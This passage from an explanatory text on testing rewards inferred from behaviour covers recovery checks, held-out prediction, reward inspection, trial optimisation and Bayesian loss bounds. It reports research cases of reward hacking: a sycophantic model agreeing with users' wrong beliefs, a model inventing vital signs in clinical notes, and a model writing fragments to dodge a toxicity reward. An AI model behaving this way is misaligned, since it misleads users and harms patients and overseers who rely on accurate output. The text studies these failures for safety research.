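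The two estimated weights also have a correlation of about 0.94, although every simulated cook had the same true weights. Wilson and Collins advise looking for such correlations. An observer who missed this one might study many real cooks and report that those who mind their own costs more also care more about their partners, when the correlation came from the fitting.

If the estimates are biased or barely track the true values, Wilson and Collins suspect a bug in the code, which they call fairly likely, or an experiment that can't support the model. Recovery may also work only for some kinds of people. In their example, simulated players make 1,000 choices between two slot machines that pay out 20 and 80 per cent of the time. The fit recovers the rationality parameter best when its true value is between about 1 and 10. Above 10, players behave almost identically whatever the value.

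The observer should then simulate cooks who break the behavioural model. A cook who decides one onion in ten by coin toss produces estimates of 1.21 and 2.42. Both are 13 per cent too low, but their ratio is still one half, so an observer who needs only the ratio can use them. The cook who only answers requests causes a worse error, because the fit returns 1.39 for the partner's benefit when the true weight is 0. An observer who wants to measure concern for the partner should conclude that the two kitchens are inadequate for that purpose.

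A *confusion matrix* extends the check to whole models. The observer simulates data from each rival model, fits all the models to each data set, and counts how often the model that produced the data fits best. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* (2025) simulated 200 data sets this way and identified the right model with near certainty. It also recovered its two main parameters well, with correlations of 0.948 and 0.996 between true and estimated values.

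Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario, because real choices probably come from a more complex process than any model describes. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work that found observable differences between human data and data simulated under the standard assumptions.

### Predicting unseen choices

A model with enough parameters can fit any record of choices. Wilson and Collins describe an extreme case with one parameter per choice, each set to what the person chose, which fits the record perfectly but can't predict any new choice. The usual safeguard is to fit the model to some of the choices and test how well it predicts the rest. If habit or mood links neighbouring choices, the observer should hold out all the choices from certain shifts or certain cooks, instead of individual onion choices scattered through the record.

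Counting correct predictions is a poor way to score the result. If a cook shares 20 per cent of onions, a model that puts the chance of sharing at 20 per cent and one that puts it at 1 per cent both predict "keep" every time and are right 80 per cent of the time. But the average negative log-probability of the actual choices is 0.50 for the first model and 0.93 for the second, which is worse than the 0.69 for a model that gives each choice a 50 per cent chance.

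If a reward predicts the held-out choices no better than the cook's overall rate of sharing does, this test gives no support for it. Bad predictions may be due to the reward, the behavioural model or both, and the test doesn't show which. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping score exactly the same however many choices the observer holds out, so good predictions can't distinguish them. A wrong reward can also score the same as the right one if a flexible planner compensates for its errors, as happened when Shah and colleagues learned both the reward and the planner from scratch.

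### New kitchens and deliberate interventions

A harder test holds out a whole kitchen. If a gift costs 1.5 in kitchen C, the weights from kitchens A and B predict that the cook will share about 6 per cent of the onions, with a range of 2 to 15 per cent given the uncertainty in those weights. If the cook shares 30 of 100 onions in kitchen C, the observer should reject the combination of reward and behavioural model. With several new kitchens, the observer should look at the worst result, as Villin and colleagues do, because a machine may end up in any of them.

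Kitchen C changes only how much the cook loses by giving, so a cook who just answers requests would share 6 per cent there too. To separate the explanations, the observer has to change something that affects their predictions differently. One option is the useless-onion test. Another is to move the partner across the room, so that half of the throws miss and the expected benefit halves. The observer can work out what each explanation predicts before choosing a test.

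| Intervention | Caring cook shares | Request-answering cook shares |
|---|---|---|
| Gift costs 1.5 | 6% | 6% |
| Half of the throws miss | 11% | 20% |
| Partner's stove is broken | 6% | 20% |

If the cook is answering requests, each choice at the broken stove provides about three and a half times as much evidence as a choice with missed throws. An experimenter can calculate this before recording any choices, and it is a reason to use the broken stove.

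The value of this kind of test depends on which rivals it includes. A favoured reward that outperforms two implausible rivals may still do worse than one that nobody wrote down. Wilson and Collins insist that competing models should have a real chance of being right, and that researchers should put as much effort into fitting them as into fitting their favourite.

### Fresh evidence from the target task

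People's choices in the old kitchens provide little evidence about actions that exist only in the new one. Researchers can get that evidence directly by having people do the new task, or by showing them what the machine proposes and asking whether they approve. Oliveira and colleagues' donation task still lacks this evidence because no people played it.

When choices and judgements disagree, at least one of them doesn't simply reveal the person's values, so the observer shouldn't settle the disagreement by averaging the two.

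Even if people approve all of 300 actions drawn at random from the machine's behaviour, the machine may still act unacceptably 1 per cent of the time. If the 300 actions come from human behaviour instead, they may include none of the actions that only the machine would take.

### Inspecting what the reward responds to

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined neural-network rewards directly in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They trained the networks on the true reward's values, which is much easier than learning from human behaviour, and still found surprising errors.

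In one task, an agent moved around a small grid and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which it then covered. The network received a picture of the grid before and after each move. Michaud and colleagues first computed a *saliency map*, which shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and found that the network relied almost entirely on the second picture. They guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if none was.

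Researchers tested the guess with images they made themselves. When they removed the goal, the reward model's output was close to 1. When they added a second goal and placed the agent on the first, the output was close to 0, even though the agent had earned its reward. With many goals, the output was negative.

Michaud and colleagues found a flaw in a learned reward network, but they could not tell from the flaw alone when it would do harm. In an environment with two goals, the network's outputs were wrong, yet an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The researchers then imagined adding an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. An agent with the learned reward would head for that object and earn no true reward.

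The Atari games in the same paper show the opposite problem. In Breakout, the learned reward depended mainly on the ball's position, which seems sensible. In Seaquest, it depended on the on-screen score.

| Game | Score when trained on the true reward | Score when trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 360 | 142 |
| Seaquest | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score display removed | 934 | 540 |

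The reward that depended on a sensible feature still produced an agent with less than half the score, while the Seaquest reward remained useful without the feature it relied on most. A suspicious feature is therefore a reason to test the reward further, but a reason to reject it only if the feature can change which behaviour is best where the agent will work. Michaud and colleagues warn that finding no problems in an inspection could create a false sense of security.

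Potential shaping makes inspection harder because it can obscure a simple reward by adding large values to it. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) converts a learned reward into a simpler equivalent before plotting it. In the corridor, this could turn rewards of 9, −1 and −9 back into a single 1 for reaching the goal. The reward can also be learned in a readable form, such as a decision tree. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that this can reduce performance, and instead explains the reward after training.

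### Trial optimisation in simulation

A reward can be accurate almost everywhere and still be dangerous to optimise. Suppose a machine starts by copying a cook who, once in every 1,000 onions, hands over a mouldy one by mistake. The true reward is −1 for handing over a mouldy onion and 0 for anything else. The inferred reward is correct except that it gives a mouldy onion +1. Its average squared error on the cook's choices is only 0.004, and there is a 61 per cent chance that a test set of 500 choices contains no mouldy onion.

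Training then makes the machine more likely to choose actions with higher inferred reward. A common model of this process multiplies each action's starting probability by $e^{k r}$, where $r$ is the action's inferred reward and $k$ is the strength of optimisation. The machine hands over a mouldy onion 13 per cent of the time when $k = 5$ and 96 per cent of the time when $k = 10$.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a limit on the damage under this model of training:

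$$\text{regret} \le \frac{k}{2} \times C \times \operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward} - \text{inferred reward}).$$

The variance is over the test data, so a constant error counts as zero. The *coverage factor* $C$ is the largest ratio between how often an optimised policy takes an action and how often that action appears in the test data. The maximum is over policies trained on the inferred reward, the true reward and every mixture of the two. Regret here includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

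For the mouldy onion with $k = 10$, the variance is about 0.004 but $C$ is about 957, so the formula allows a regret of up to 19. The actual regret is 1.6. The limit is loose, but it shows the problem, which is that the test data hardly contain the action the optimised machine prefers. If half of the test cases were mouldy onions, the average squared error would be 2 instead of 0.004, which would be easy to notice.

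The proof treats each output as a single choice, but a similar factor appears when actions have consequences. Hao and colleagues bound the regret of a transferred reward by a constant times the error in the estimated values. The constant is larger when the best policy in the new environment often visits situations that are rare in the data.

A practical way to test an inferred reward is to train an agent on it in simulation and ask people to judge the actions it takes. Dandapanthula and colleagues use this principle to choose which outputs to label. They draw from what a model would produce if it were trained on the current reward or any reward close to it.

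In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief. It gave the wrong answer 3.1 per cent of the time. Optimising the model for a reward that favoured agreeing with the user raised this to 37.7 per cent. Correcting the reward with 256 labels on the model's typical answers left the error rate above 33 per cent. Using 256 labels chosen by the study's method instead reduced it to 2.1 per cent.

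In a second, more realistic experiment, a model wrote clinical notes, and the reward favoured complete documentation, including vital signs. Before training, 1.6 per cent of its notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After training, 19.8 per cent did when the reward had been corrected with eight typical notes, and 1.0 per cent did when the new method had chosen the eight notes. Another language model supplied the reference judgements, so the result doesn't show that physicians would agree. The method also assumes that the true reward lies close to the current one, which its inventors say usually can't be verified.

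A reward should fail trial optimisation if the agent scores highly through behaviour that people don't want, as the robot did when it carried its spoon past the mouth. Testers should also doubt a reward if other rewards fit the record equally well but produce agents that behave differently. Passing the trial is evidence only about situations that occur in the simulator. If the simulated kitchen never contains a mouldy onion, for example, the trial can't reveal whether the agent would misuse one.

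### Language models with known training rewards

Experimenters can also run a recovery test on a language model, which is more complicated than a simulated cook. They train the model on a known reward, infer a reward from what it writes, and compare the two rewards.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) inferred rewards from two small language models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, that had been trained with a toxicity classifier as the reward. The algorithm looked for a reward that scored the trained model's outputs above those of the model before training. The main accuracy figures are 84 per cent for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one, but these measure agreement with toxicity labels for sentences, not with the training reward.

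In an appendix, the larger model's inferred reward agreed with the training reward on 72.0 per cent of the test sentences. A reward from a failed run, which classified every sentence as non-toxic, agreed on 64.2 per cent. By this measure, the inferred reward was only a little better than a constant answer.

Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the inferred rewards. The table shows the measured probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

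| Reward used in training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Original training reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Inferred reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Reward inferred from a failed run | 16.5% | 23.6% |

For the smaller model, the inferred reward worked about as well as the original reward, while the reward inferred from the failed run did harm. The larger model's result is weak evidence because the original training had barely changed that model's behaviour.

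Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied Bayesian IRL, which produces a distribution over rewards, to models of up to 8 billion parameters. They tested the inferred reward by measuring how often it gave the trained model's text a higher score than the original model's text for the same prompt, where guessing would be right half of the time.

| Training goal | 1-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
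|---|---|---|
| Less toxic text | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| More helpful text | 72.5% | 72.9% |

In one experiment, the algorithm was given its data in five rounds, and the rewards it inferred were used to train a language model. The model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". When trained on rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently and became less toxic at about the same rate as a model trained on the original reward.

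Predictive accuracy would have been little help in detecting this failure, which trial optimisation exposed. In a separate comparison, a reward inferred in a single round predicted 76.0 per cent of pairs correctly, slightly more than the 75.2 per cent after five rounds, although Bou and colleagues found single-round inference more prone to this kind of failure.

Their measures of uncertainty call for more caution. The distribution over rewards narrowed with each round, which they take as evidence that ambiguity was shrinking, but a distribution can also narrow around a wrong answer if the behavioural model is wrong. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty about a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation probably arises because their reward is a weighted sum of features, so unusually large features increase both distance and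 uncertainty. In a more informative test, they added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and checked whether they could detect the affected outputs. Detection based on uncertainty scored 0.86 to 0.88 on a scale where chance is 0.5, while a toxicity classifier scored below 0.6.

Both papers test the inference on demonstrators that an algorithm trained to pursue a single reward. People are not trained this way, so success in these tests shows only that the method can recover rewards from artificial demonstrators.

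### Giving the agent a range of rewards

Several rewards may remain plausible even after every test, and giving the agent only the best-fitting one discards that uncertainty. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the whole distribution over rewards from Bayesian IRL to estimate how badly a policy might do.

Their method draws many rewards from the distribution and computes, for each one, how much less return the proposed policy gets than the best policy for that reward. It then takes a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th, with a small allowance for the finite sample. If the result is too high, the agent can ask for more demonstrations before it acts.

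In a simulated driving task, Brown and Niekum used one 100-step demonstration to judge three policies. They compared their limit with a simpler one, which takes the worst case over all rewards and depends only on how far the policy's feature counts differ from the demonstrator's.

| Policy | Collisions | Bayesian limit on loss | Worst-case limit on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
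| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, hits cars on purpose | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case limit ranks the safe driver last because that driver's preference for one lane makes its feature counts differ most from the demonstrator's. The Bayesian limit ranks all three drivers correctly because it gives little weight to rewards that would make the demonstrator's choices unlikely.

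That strength depends on the behavioural model. In another experiment, simulated demonstrators took a random action 20 per cent of the time. The limit was nearly always above the true loss when Brown and Niekum set the rationality parameter between about 1 and 10, but it was often too low when they set it to 50, which treats the demonstrator as almost perfect. They leave the choice of this parameter to future work.

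Leaving a motive out of the behavioural model is worse than getting a parameter wrong. Suppose the cook helps only when asked, but the model leaves out requests. With enough choices from kitchens A and B, the distribution converges on a weight of 1.39 for the partner's benefit, and the calculated limit on loss approaches zero. In a kitchen where a gift costs 0.4, the machine then gives useful onions to a partner who hasn't asked. Each gift gains 0.28 under the inferred reward but loses 1.11 under the cook's true reward. To guard against this, the observer has to include rival behavioural models in the distribution as well as rival weights.

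An agent can also use the range to choose its behaviour. Brown and Niekum gave an agent a single demonstration of a route that avoided red squares. The best-fitting reward made red only slightly worse than white, so the policy based on it crossed red squares from a new starting point. They then changed the policy one square at a time to lower the 99th-percentile loss. The resulting policy avoided red squares because red might be much worse than the best-fitting reward implied.

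This kind of caution also requires data on fewer actions. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares an agent that maximises a single estimated reward with a *pessimistic* one, which allows for the possibility that the estimate is too high. For one-step choices, the first agent's guarantee requires data on every action that a candidate reward might favour, while the pessimistic agent's guarantee requires good data only on the best action. The pessimistic method is harder to implement, however, and if the plausible rewards disagree about everything, the agent may keep every onion even when its partner needs one.

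### Does validation require knowing the values already?

Measures such as EPIC and STARC can compare an inferred reward with the true one, but Michaud and colleagues point out that people learn rewards when nobody can write the true one down. An observer who knew the cook's values well enough to check the machine's reward would not need to infer them.

The objection is correct about complete validation, but it is weaker against the tests in this section, because people can often recognise a bad result without being able to state a general rule. A cook who can't list the weights on costs, thanks and fairness can still see that handing over a mouldy onion is wrong. One such clear case is enough to reject a reward, so testers don't need the answer for every case that specifying a reward would require. Michaud and colleagues also expect goals to stay simpler than the means of achieving them,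 as when a passenger knows that a driver is heading for the airport but can't predict the turns.

Judgements still need interpreting, though, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them too. An observer who treats the cook's approval as evidence has to assume that it reflects the cook's values.

An inferred reward is hardest to test when the person has no settled view. Suppose the machine starts slicing onions before handing them over, and the cook, who has never considered this, can't say whether it is better. More questions may help the cook form an opinion, but the machine could not have inferred that opinion from the earlier choices, because the cook did not yet hold it.
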